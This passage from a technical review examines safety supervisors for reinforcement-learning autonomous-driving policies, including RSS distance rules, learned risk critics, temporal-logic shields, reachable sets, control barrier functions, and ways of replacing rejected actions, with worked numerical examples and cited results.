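Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 metres and reaches 26 m/s. It then needs 26²/8 = 84.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25²/16 ≈ 39.1 metres. The minimum gap is 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 metres.

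If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 56.3 metres and the minimum gap to about 30 metres. Changing this single number nearly halves the result. The other parameters matter too:

| Change from the example | Minimum gap | As headway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 m | 2.3 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 30 m | 1.2 s |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 45 m | 1.8 s |
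| Response time of 1 second | 78 m | 3.1 s |
| Front car can stop instantly | 97 m | 3.9 s |

Two supervisors that both use RSS can therefore disagree about every gap between 30 and 58 metres.

When the gap is too small, RSS lets the car accelerate at no more than a_acc during the response time. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A supervisor can allow any proposed action that stays within these limits. With several cars nearby, it computes an acceleration limit for each one and applies the strictest.

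Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for motion along the road using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion. The proof holds for any parameter values that satisfy its assumptions, but it can't establish that those values are right for a particular road.

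### Objections to the model, and replies

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how the formula would work on real roads. The analysis was part of a joint project to validate and improve RSS, and Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported it. Their main concern is that nobody knows the braking parameters exactly. Worn brakes, puddles, slopes and tight bends reduce how hard the rear car can brake. New tyres or upgraded brakes may let the front car brake harder than expected. The two cars can also have different grip on the same stretch of road, if the front car's wheels are on cleared tarmac and the rear car's are on ice.

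One calculation for two cars at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, gave required gaps from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how hard each car could brake. A supervisor that always assumed the worst case would be useless on a dry summer road, but assuming dry-road braking would be unsafe on ice.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision when the rear car has better brakes. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, but they can collide while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and no acceleration, the formula requires a gap of only 4.6 metres. The rear car needs 18.6 metres, because it closes 5.4 metres during the response time and another 13.2 before the speeds match. The original proof excludes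 this case by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. The error arises when an engineer enters the actual braking ability of the vehicle ahead, such as a heavily loaded lorry.

Supporters of RSS accept that the parameters involve a compromise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a very high b_max makes the model more reliable but the car extremely defensive. In the limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. They argue that regulators should set the values, which can differ for wet or icy roads. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly argues that a car that had to guarantee safety behind any vehicle in the world would keep extremely long distances, so the parameters have to reflect what a society considers reasonable.

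This answers the criticism that RSS is impractical, but it doesn't explain how the car should determine which values apply. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as a dry, flat highway or a hill with patches of ice. Each category has fixed limits, and the car can use a distance proven safe within them. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right category. They suggest basing that choice on evidence such as temperature, maps and recent rain, but leave the mathematics of switching between categories to future work.

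No following distance can prevent every crash, because another driver may cut in a few metres ahead or the leader may swerve to reveal a stopped car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car boxed in on a busy highway has no action that rules out a collision, and they aim only to ensure that the car never causes one. A car can therefore still crash when a supervisor based on RSS is working as designed.

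### What a learned risk score measures

All the checks so far need a person to write down what makes a situation dangerous. A safety critic learns this from examples. It is a neural network that estimates how much harm will follow if the car takes action a in state s. In a common design, it estimates the same discounted sum of costs that constrained training limits, for instance with a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise:

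Q_risk(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ].

The critic learns the same way as the network that estimates the return, but with costs in place of rewards. Its score combines how likely a collision is with how soon it would happen. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the drive ends at the first crash, a collision that is certain to happen in 22 steps scores 0.9²² ≈ 0.098, so a threshold of 0.1 would let the action pass.

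In *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), developed at the self-driving company Nuro, a model that imitates human driving first proposes a set of trajectories. One learned critic estimates the progress each trajectory would bring, and another estimates its risk. The supervisor discards every trajectory whose risk exceeds a threshold ε, and the driving policy chooses among the rest. If none remain, a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk takes over.

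Collisions are rare, so a critic that learned only from one step to the next would be slow to connect a crash with the decisions that led to it. CIMRL therefore passes information back over many steps at once. A condition in the printed training formula seems to be reversed. The formula counts only the immediate cost when the estimated risk is below the threshold, and counts future risk when the estimate is above it. According to the text, the method ignores everything after the first failure, which would require the opposite.

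In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded Waymo traffic, CIMRL had a collision rate of 16.8%, compared with 41.3% for the imitation model's most probable trajectory. A standard reinforcement learning method reached 18.0%, so the experiment gives little evidence of what the risk critic itself adds.

Booher and colleagues also tested CIMRL on 30,000 difficult scenes in Nuro's own simulator. The scores are apparently relative to pure imitation, which is listed at 100 for both collisions and getting stuck. CIMRL scored 82 for collisions and 55 for getting stuck. Adding trajectories from hand-written planning rules lowered the score for getting stuck to 17 but raised the one for collisions to 88. Some collisions were unavoidable because the other cars replayed recorded movements and did not react. The team then ran policies trained with CIMRL on public roads, but the paper gives no collision figures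 for those drives.

CIMRL's score depends on how the policy would drive after the proposed action. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a critic for humanoid robots that asks what the best possible driving could still achieve. They define a harm function h(s) that is positive when the robot violates the safety requirement and negative otherwise. The critic estimates the highest value that h will reach if every later action is chosen to keep it low. Its training target is

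y = (1 − γ_h)·h(s) + γ_h·max{h(s), Q(s′, μ(s′))},

where s′ is the next state, γ_h is a discount factor, and μ is a backup policy that tries to find the least harmful next action. The "max" keeps the worst moment instead of adding up costs. For a car, h could be the negative of the gap to the vehicle ahead. The car in the first section, 39 metres from a stationary queue at 20 m/s, has h = −39 and looks safe. A perfect critic would still give every action a positive score, because even full braking ends in a collision.

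An action passes if Q(s, a) + δ ≤ 0, where δ is a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues state that this check estimates safety but does not certify it. The network makes errors, the backup policy may miss the best action, and the discount shifts the result. In simulation, a humanoid walking near a protected region stayed safe in 99.95% of cases and kept 97% of the return it had achieved without the filter. The paper contains no driving experiment.

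### Choosing a threshold

Engineers can check a distance threshold against braking distance, but a threshold on a learned score is harder to interpret. Booher and colleagues give no value for their threshold, ε. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) leaves the limit to the user, and picks the action with the lowest predicted risk if none meets it. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.3 on a learned estimate of whether the original policy can remain safe. In one test scenario from real driving logs, the estimate fell below 0.3 nine seconds into the drive and stayed there, and the original policy later crashed. The edited policy avoided the collision and handed control back at 9.9 seconds. The threshold worked in this scenario, but one scenario is not enough to estimate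 how often it raises false alarms.

The training data affect what a risk score means. In *SARAD*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict collisions on a simulated highway. They used 20,000 examples from the three frames before a crash and 20,000 from moments without collision risk. The model gives each action a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, rule-based manoeuvres such as emergency braking take over.

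Half of these examples come from just before a crash, but such moments are rare on the road. If they make up one in 1,000 and the model's scores are accurate on the balanced data, a score of 0.9 corresponds to an actual probability of about 0.9%. The score can still rank actions correctly, but an engineer who reads it as a probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 100.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, argue that learned safety critics often have this kind of problem: their outputs do not match the real probability of failure, which can make a robot overly cautious. The obvious target, the probability of never failing, is of little use because in a noisy world it is usually zero for every state. They use the fact that, over long periods, the probability of still being safe after t steps shrinks by a nearly constant factor:

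Z(t, s) ≈ k·φ(s)·λᵗ.

Here k is a constant, λ describes the safety of the policy as a whole, and φ(s) describes the relative safety of each state. With λ = 0.999, the probability falls to about 37% of its initial level over 1,000 steps. A related function scores individual actions. Jang and colleagues learned these quantities from recorded behaviour and tested them on simulated control tasks and a robot arm that prepares food, so their value for driving remains untested.

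Even a score that rises before a crash may rise too late. *SAFER* (2026), a driving planner with a learned collision predictor, replays the actions recorded before a collision. The predicted probability begins to rise about 0.8 seconds ahead and reaches 0.33 just before impact, so a threshold of 0.5 would never have triggered. A threshold low enough to trigger as the probability began to rise would have left about 0.8 seconds, in which a car braking at 8 m/s² slows by only 6.4 m/s. In a busy junction where no collision was imminent, the probability for the chosen plan stayed below 0.003, so a threshold much lower than 0.5 might be workable, though two scenes are too few to choose one.

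### Situations outside the training data

A neural network returns a score for any input, but in a situation unlike its training data the score may be badly wrong with no sign of the error. The risk of such errors depends on which policy drove while the data were collected. Liu and colleagues train a network to predict how each action will change the time to collision, using data from a policy that acts at random, but a trained policy will approach intersections differently. Baheri and colleagues instead use recordings from a policy that had already learned to drive, which probably produced fewer of the near-misses that matter most.

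Liu and colleagues' network also treats an action's effect as proportional to its size. This can be wrong at a crossing, where gentle braking may put the car directly in another car's path while hard braking stops it before it gets there.

CIMRL reduces the problem by scoring only trajectories from its proposal generator, so the critic does not have to evaluate arbitrary steering commands. The surrounding traffic can still differ from the training data. To guard against unreliable scores, FAITH keeps old records of unsafe and borderline situations as the policy improves, so that the critic does not forget them. It sometimes lets the backup policy act during training, which gives the critic data on actions it will later evaluate. In the humanoid experiments, it also penalises the backup policy for straying far from recorded actions.

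A supervisor can also treat unfamiliarity as a danger in itself. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds its prediction model's uncertainty to the predicted cost and compares the total with a threshold, which changes with the size of the model's prediction errors in the current situation. When the total exceeds the threshold, a human, a rule-based controller or a separately trained policy takes over, and the system learns from what that expert does.

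After one round of retraining on new data, SAFER's collisions with pedestrians fell from 8.8 to 5.5 per 100 kilometres, and those with vehicles fell from 20.6 to 16.0. But the share of drives in which the car got blocked rose from 6.6% to 11.0%, and the overall driving score did not improve significantly.

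## Checks that aim at a guarantee

A learned risk score can be wrong with no outward sign, so a supervisor that relies on one can't promise that the car will stay safe. The RSS distance rule does support such a promise for a car following another, because its proof starts from stated limits on how both cars accelerate and brake. Several research groups have built supervisors with similar proofs for lane changes, junctions and race tracks. All of these proofs need three conditions:

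- The car starts in a state from which it can remain safe.
- The model of the car and the traffic covers everything they really do.
- The check is recursively feasible, so that after any approved action another approved action will exist.

### The induction argument

In their survey of provably safe reinforcement learning, Krasowski and colleagues derive the guarantee by induction:

1. At the start, at least one action passes the check.
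2. The car carries out an action that passes. By the definition of the check, every state the model predicts after this action is free of collisions and offers another action that passes.
3. The model covers real behaviour, so the state the car actually reaches is one of the predicted ones.
4. The car is now in the same position as at the start, one step later. The argument repeats until the drive ends.

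If something happens that the model excludes, step 3 fails and the proof does not cover the rest of the drive. Krasowski and colleagues call a model that meets the second condition conformant. Such a model can be far simpler than reality. For example, it need not predict when another driver will brake, as long as it allows for braking at any moment.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

The car in the earlier example approaches a stationary queue at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose its check tests only whether the car will still be clear of the queue a tenth of a second later. At a gap of 41 metres, holding speed passes the check because the car will still be 39 metres away. It passes again at 39 metres, at 37 and so on, twenty times in all. The check first rejects it at a gap of one metre, where full braking would reduce the impact speed only to 19.7 m/s.

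The fatal approval was the first of the twenty, because at 39 metres the car has already left the safe set.

Krasowski and colleagues describe two remedies. An engineer can compute the safe set in advance, so that the supervisor only has to test whether the next state lies inside it. Alternatively, the supervisor can predict further ahead, until the car reaches a state that is safe to stay in, such as a standstill in its lane. The constructions below use one remedy or the other, and some combine them.

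### Shields built from temporal-logic rules

Temporal logic extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators for time. G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next moment", so G(r ∨ X g) states that at every moment, r holds or g holds one step later. An engineer can write safety rules in this language, and a program can turn those rules into a shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the procedure with a 100-litre water tank. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and whenever the inflow valve switches, it must keep its new setting for three seconds. The engineer supplies these rules and a coarse model of the tank, in which up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open.

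The program combines the rules and the model into a game with 602 states. One player, the environment, picks any water level the model permits, and the other opens or closes the valve. The program then removes every state from which the environment could force a violation. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside it. It forbids opening the valve when the water level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

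Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated car that learns to drive around a block without hitting the walls. Their program built the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. But the model was tiny, since its only input was which side of the car, if any, was close to a wall, and there was no other traffic.

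Traffic makes the game much larger. If an engineer divides a car's position into 50 cells and its speed into 10 levels, one car has 500 possible states and three cars have 125 million. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that builds shields from a model that leaves out every feature irrelevant to safety. The user sets a probability threshold for the shield to enforce, so the guarantee can be probabilistic.

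A shield gives no protection when something happens that its model excludes. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the shield's side wins if such an event occurs, so the shield is not designed to handle it.

### Set-based prediction

A supervisor does not need a list of all traffic situations in advance if it computes, during the drive, everywhere that nearby cars could reach. The area each car could reach grows quickly. If another car may brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², its position along the road is uncertain by 4 metres in either direction after one second and by 16 metres after two.

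*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) applies this idea to highway driving. The policy chooses whether to change to the left lane, change to the right lane or stay in its lane. For each manoeuvre, a planner generates possible trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds and discards those the car could not physically drive. The supervisor adds full braking to the end of the planned trajectory. A tool called SPOT calculates the regions other vehicles could occupy, given their physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing on a highway.

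A manoeuvre passes if the car's own path never overlaps these regions and ends in a state that is safe to remain in. The attached braking only shows that the car could stop, and the car never carries it out. The policy chooses among the manoeuvres that pass. If none passes, a cruise controller with its own safety proof takes over.

The researchers trained and tested policies on highD, a dataset with 5.1 hours of traffic recorded at six places on German highways. In each scenario, they replaced one recorded car with the learning car and made the removed car's final position the goal. Scenarios lasted about 12.5 seconds, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing. They used two types of policy network, one with a memory of earlier moments and one without.

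| Policy network | Supervisor | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | No | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Without memory | No | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| With memory | Yes | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| Without memory | Yes | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The supervisor reduced collisions from roughly 1% of drives to zero, but it raised the share of drives that missed the goal from 3–5% to 12.5–25%. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff explain that in dense traffic the predicted regions leave the car little room.

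The supervisor also needed a lot of computation, because it had to plan and check every manoeuvre instead of just the chosen one. An average training step took 5.46 seconds with the supervisor, almost 49 times as long as the 0.112 seconds without it. Training with the supervisor needed a third as many steps, so it took 16 times as long overall.

How cautious such a supervisor is depends on its physical limits. The safe distance in this study is

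d_safe = (v_r² − v_f²) / (2·a_max) + v_r·t_react,

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front car, a_max = 11.5 m/s² is the hardest braking for both, and t_react = 0.32 seconds is the reaction time. Two cars at 25 m/s need only 8 metres between them, compared with 58 metres in the RSS example of the previous section. Both figures come from valid formulas. The difference lies mainly in the assumed braking, since RSS assumed that the rear car might brake only half as hard as the front one.

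As with RSS, engineers who choose these limits have to trade caution against progress. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff suggest comparing the limits with recorded behaviour. If a recorded driver exceeds a limit, it is too narrow, but even a limit that fits every recording might be exceeded by some other driver.

#### The same approach at junctions

The trade-off is harsher in cities. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff tested a related supervisor on about 4,800 scenarios from three junctions in Aachen in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*. One part checks distances within lanes, and the other keeps the car out of any area of the junction that another vehicle could occupy at the same time. Each approved plan ends in a fallback in which the car either brakes to a standstill or accelerates until it has left the junction and then brakes.

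With both the junction check and the lane check active, the car caused no collisions, but it reached its goal in only 25–30% of the test scenarios. Without them, it reached the goal in 44–75% and collided in 1.4–7.2%. The junction check caused most of the lost progress. With the lane check alone, the car reached the goal in 55–76% of scenarios, which was better than the unsupervised car at two of the three junctions, but it still collided in 1.9–4.6%.

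The model contained no traffic lights or signs, so the supervisor had to allow for cars entering from every side. The researchers left out a fourth junction because the supervised car mostly stopped there. They expect that adding urban traffic rules would make the car less cautious, but the proof would then depend on other drivers obeying those rules.

### Safe sets computed in advance

When the surroundings don't change, a computer can work out the whole safe set before the drive. *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022) did this for a racing car one-tenth the size of a Formula 1 car. The supervisor let an untrained policy learn on the physical vehicle.

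They divided the track map into 40 blocks per metre, the car's heading into 41 angles and the steering range into 9 settings. The speed was constant at 2 m/s. The algorithm then computes a viability kernel, the set of states from which the car can stay on the track indefinitely:

1. Begin with every position and heading on the track.
2. For each remaining state, calculate where each steering setting would take the car.
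3. Delete the state if none of the settings leads to a remaining state.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no more states disappear.

Early rounds remove states in which the car is close to the barrier and facing it, because no steering angle can turn the car in time. Later rounds remove states further back if all their successors have been removed. During driving, the supervisor only has to simulate the next state and check whether it is in the kernel. One step is enough because the kernel already accounts for all later steps.

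If the next state is outside the kernel, a standard path-following controller steers the car towards the centre line. The kernel guarantees that a safe steering angle exists, but not that this controller will use it. Evans and colleagues rely on the argument that steering towards the centre moves the car away from the barriers.

The policy trained for two laps, about 800 decisions, in roughly ten minutes, and the car never crashed. There was no traffic, and the car's speed was fixed. The grid already holds 65,600 states for each square metre of track, and adding ten speed levels would raise that to 656,000. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability yields the least restrictive supervisor possible, but the computation it needs also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*,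 therefore reject it for many cars.

#### The Robust Action Governor

Three state variables are enough to describe a car following another on a straight road: the gap, the difference in speed and the following car's speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) computes a safe set for this case without a grid. The supervisor must keep the time headway between 1 and 2 seconds. The learning car can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², the lead car at up to 1.5 m/s², and each time step lasts half a second.

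The method starts from the unsafe states and works outwards. X₀ contains every state that violates the headway limits. X_k contains every state from which the lead car could force a violation within k steps, whatever the learning car does. For example, a learning car at 20 m/s is 21 metres behind a lead car at 15 m/s. Its headway of 1.05 seconds is within the limits. But if the lead car brakes at 1.5 m/s², the headway falls below one second after two steps, even if the learning car brakes as hard as it can, so the state belongs to X₂.

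The safe set consists of all states that never enter any X_k. Li and colleagues stop at k = 10, which they treat as large enough. A state outside X₁₀ is guaranteed to be safe only for the next five seconds, unless the sets have stopped growing by k = 10. While the car drives, the supervisor searches for the acceleration closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the next state in the safe set for every permitted movement of the lead car. This took about 30 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer.

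In 20 training runs, the supervised car never violated the headway limits. The unsupervised car violated them often at first and occasionally after training. The early violations occurred because its initial policy targeted a headway of 2.5 seconds. The lead car's speeds and the ±1.5 m/s² acceleration limits both came from FTP-75, a standard test cycle for city driving. The lead car could not exceed those acceleration limits in the experiment, so the second condition of the proof was guaranteed to hold.

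The safe set can also depend on a particular policy. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* adds a second network to the safety estimate described in the previous section, to find unsafe states from which a correction could still return the car to safety. The method changes the policy's own output in those states, so it is not an external supervisor. In 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded urban driving, it reduced safety incidents by 48%. Its guarantee holds for the exact sets, which the networks only approximate.

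### Control barrier functions

Instead of storing a set, a supervisor can measure how far the car is from leaving it. A control barrier function h(s) is a safety margin that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The supervisor accepts an action if the next state s′ satisfies

h(s′) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(s), with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

With λ = 0.1, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth per step. If the condition holds at every step, a margin that starts positive never becomes negative.

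For a car following another, the margin could be the gap beyond a headway of T seconds, h = d − T·v. Over a short step Δt, the gap changes by (v_f − v)·Δt and the car's speed by a·Δt. Substituting these into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ (v_f − v + λh/Δt) / T.

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 50 metres behind one at 20 m/s, with T = 1.5 s, Δt = 0.1 s and λ = 0.02. The margin is 50 − 37.5 = 12.5 metres, and the acceleration limit is (−5 + 2.5)/1.5 ≈ −1.7 m/s². The supervisor allows the policy to brake at 2 m/s², but if the policy proposes to hold speed, the supervisor changes this to the nearest permitted action, braking at 1.7 m/s².

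The calculation is fast, but the car may be unable to brake as hard as the formula requires. In the queue example, with the gap itself as the margin and λ = 0.1, the condition lets the gap shrink by a tenth per step. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 metres per step, so the check allows it to hold its speed until the gap is 20 metres, although it needs 40 metres to stop. Xu and colleagues point out that no general method produces a valid barrier function when braking is limited, so engineers often use a plausible margin without proof that an allowed action will always exist.

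#### Looking ahead to a standstill

Xu and colleagues address this by calculating the margin over a complete emergency stop. At each step, their supervisor simulates every vehicle braking fully from then on while steering along its lane. The new margin, B(s), is the smallest clearance at any point in this simulation, and the supervisor applies the barrier condition to B instead of h.

For the queue, B is the gap minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2b). Holding 20 m/s reduces B by 2 metres per step. With λ = 0.1, this meets the condition only while B is at least 20 metres, which means a gap of at least 60 metres. The supervisor therefore starts to slow the car 20 metres before the last point at which it could stop. Full braking leaves B unchanged, so it always satisfies the condition. An allowed action exists at every step, which proves recursive feasibility.

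The prediction has to run until every vehicle has stopped. At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds, that takes up to 42 steps. The computation stays manageable because the supervisor chooses only the present action, and the emergency stop supplies all later ones. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a whole sequence of future actions that ends in a safe set. This gives it more ways to reach safety, but it has to solve a larger optimisation problem.

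A supervisor that relies on one prepared manoeuvre evaluates the policy only by whether that manoeuvre would still keep the car safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, calls this an underappreciated weakness. For example, a car 39 metres from the queue might still be able to escape into an empty lane, but a supervisor whose only backup is to brake in its own lane can't confirm this.

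Xu and colleagues tested their supervisor on simulated vehicles that a learned policy steers through a roundabout and an intersection modelled on real maps. The supervisor prevented all of the policy's collisions, whereas existing filters allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or resorted to full braking far more often. They also compared the supervised policies with recorded roundabout traffic, which comprised 1,264 human-driven vehicles and 115 kilometres of driving. The supervised policies had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

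Part of the improvement may come from more accurate shapes. Xu and colleagues represent each vehicle as a rectangle of its actual size, while many barrier functions use a circle. A circle around a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is about 4.8 metres across, which is wider than a lane.

The proof assumes that all automated vehicles cooperate and share their positions and routes over a radio link with no delays or failures. It covers the moments when the controller runs, but not the intervals between them.

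A barrier function also does not guarantee that the car reaches its destination. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that adding a barrier-function filter to a stable controller can make the system circle endlessly or come to rest in the wrong place. In obstacle-avoidance simulations, they could remove these unwanted resting points by tuning the controller and the filter together, but their method is limited to linear systems.

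### What "provably safe" covers

Like the designers of RSS, researchers often aim to prove only that the car won't cause a crash. They call this weaker property legal or passive safety. Krasowski and colleagues explain in their survey that an unavoidable collision that someone else causes does not violate it.

Both studies that use recorded German traffic leave out collisions that the learning car did not cause, such as when another vehicle hits it from behind. This is reasonable because the recorded cars follow their original paths and can't react to the learning car. But it means that their 0% collision rate covers only collisions for which the researchers held the car responsible. If the supervisor braked abruptly and the car behind failed to stop, the rate would still be zero.

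The requirement of a safe start also affects which scenarios are evaluated. In the urban study, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff excluded scenarios in which the car began outside the safe set or another vehicle appeared close to it during the first planning cycle. The proof does not cover these cases, though on a real road a vehicle can emerge from behind a parked van at any time.

"Provably safe" therefore means that the car will not cause a specified kind of accident if it starts in the safe set, the model covers what happens, and the software and sensors work as assumed. The Robust Action Governor's guarantee holds only if the lead car never brakes harder than 1.5 m/s². The racing car's guarantee holds for an empty track at 2 m/s. The urban supervisor received the exact position and speed of every vehicle, with nothing hidden from view, and its scenarios contained no pedestrians or cyclists.

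## What happens to a rejected action

The proofs in the previous section only require the car to carry out an action that passes the check. Often several actions pass, and the designer has to choose which one replaces the rejected action. Two cars whose supervisors use the same check can therefore drive quite differently.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose that in the current state a policy accelerates with probability 0.5, keeps its speed with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.2. The check rejects accelerating.

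Masking removes accelerating before the policy chooses. The supervisor then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the masked policy is

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a)·π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s),

where the sum runs over the approved actions Aφ(s). Keeping speed gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and braking gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

With replacement, the policy chooses an action first, and the supervisor substitutes ψ(s) if that action fails the check. Krasowski and colleagues found two common versions of ψ in the literature. One is a failsafe controller. If it always brakes, the 0.5 probability of accelerating is added to braking, which rises to 0.7. The other picks an approved action at random, which splits the 0.5 evenly among the approved actions.

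Projection picks the approved action closest to the rejected one:

ã = argmin dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1.

This requires a distance between actions. If keeping speed counts as closer to accelerating than braking does, it receives the whole 0.5.

| Method | Accelerate | Keep speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement with braking | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
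| Replacement with a random approved action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Only masking preserves the policy's 3:2 preference for keeping speed over braking. Replacing the rejected action with braking reverses it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, the policy can rank its actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked one that passes. In this example, that would give the same result as projection.

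Masking suits a small set of discrete manoeuvres, because the supervisor must check every one at each step. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists lane changes and intersections among driving applications. Replacement with a failsafe controller needs only one check and one prepared action, however many actions the policy has. Projection fits discrete manoeuvres poorly, because it is not obvious whether a left lane change is closer to braking or to accelerating.

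### Steering angles and accelerations

A policy that sets the steering and pedals directly has infinitely many possible actions, so a supervisor can't check them one by one. Projection is especially common for such policies, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

For example, suppose a policy picks any acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s² with equal probability, and the check approves only −1 m/s² or below. A quarter of the proposals pass. Projection changes the other three quarters to exactly −1 m/s², whether the policy proposed −0.9 or 2. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this effect action aliasing. It matters for training because all these proposals then receive the same reward. Random replacement would instead spread them evenly between −2 and −1 m/s².

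With two controls, the replacement action also depends on how the designer measures the distance between actions. Suppose the policy proposes to drive straight on at constant speed, and the car can avoid an obstacle either by braking at 3 m/s² or by steering 5 degrees. If the distance formula uses these numbers directly, braking is closer because 3 is less than 5. If it uses radians, 5 degrees becomes 0.087, so steering is closer. Readers can't tell which action the supervisor would choose if a paper specifies only that it picks "the closest safe action".

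Projection also tends to keep the car at the edge of what the check allows. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that this often left few approved actions at the next step, and that several unsafe proposals in a row could quickly shrink the set of approved actions. Small numerical errors sometimes made the optimisation problem unsolvable, so they had to reuse an earlier solution or call a failsafe controller. They suggest projecting to a point inside the approved set, some margin from its edge.

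Krasowski and colleagues also propose a form of masking for continuous actions, which rescales the policy's full range to the approved range. If the full range runs from a_min to a_max and the approved range from l to u, the car carries out

ã = l + (a − a_min)·(u − l) / (a_max − a_min).

If the full range is −2 to 2 m/s² and the approved range is −1 to 1 m/s², a proposal of 1 m/s² becomes 0.5, although the check would have accepted it unchanged. The method requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it can't handle the car in the earlier example, which has to brake.

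### Comparing the three methods in one benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same precomputed safe set. The researchers trained policies with five learning algorithms, running each from ten random starting points.

None of the supervised policies violated the safety limits. Replacement with random safe actions earned the highest reward on average and intervened much less often than projection. Nearly all policies did about equally well on the pendulum, so the ranking depends mainly on the quadrotor results. Results also differed greatly between algorithms, which the averages don't show. The table compares quadrotor policies trained with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, and with two versions of PPO, which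 can handle both continuous and discrete actions. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are intervention rates.

| Method | TD3 | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.19 (12%) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) |
| Replacement, failsafe controller | −0.26 (5%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) |
| Projection | −0.25 (26%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) |
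| Masking | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.25 |

Masking did best with TD3 and worst with continuous PPO, where projection also beat random replacement. The table gives no intervention rates for masking because a masked policy never proposes a rejected action. Krasowski and colleagues instead used a measure based on the size of the approved set, but this measure isn't comparable with the other rates. The results also depend on which learning tuples the algorithm stores, and adding a penalty for rejected actions worked best.

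Krasowski and colleagues think their results will probably transfer to real systems, since engineers often check those with simplified models too. For driving, the evidence for this is weak. The quadrotor has to hover at a fixed point with no other traffic, so its safe set never changes. A random safe action does it little harm, but a random safe manoeuvre on a highway might be a pointless lane change that surprises the driver behind. The researchers call for tests on more complex tasks and say it is still unclear how much the choice of ψ matters there.

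Their survey mentions two direct comparisons in driving, and these disagree. For adaptive cruise control, a 2021 study by Brosowsky and others found that masking learned slightly faster than projection. A 2022 study by Wang found that a masked policy reached its goal less often than one with projection, but the masked policy had only three actions to choose from, which may explain the difference. Practice is divided as well. Of the 47 methods in the survey, 18 concern driving: seven use replacement, six masking and five projection. (The seven include the 2019 lane-changing supervisor, although its paper contains no proof of safety.)

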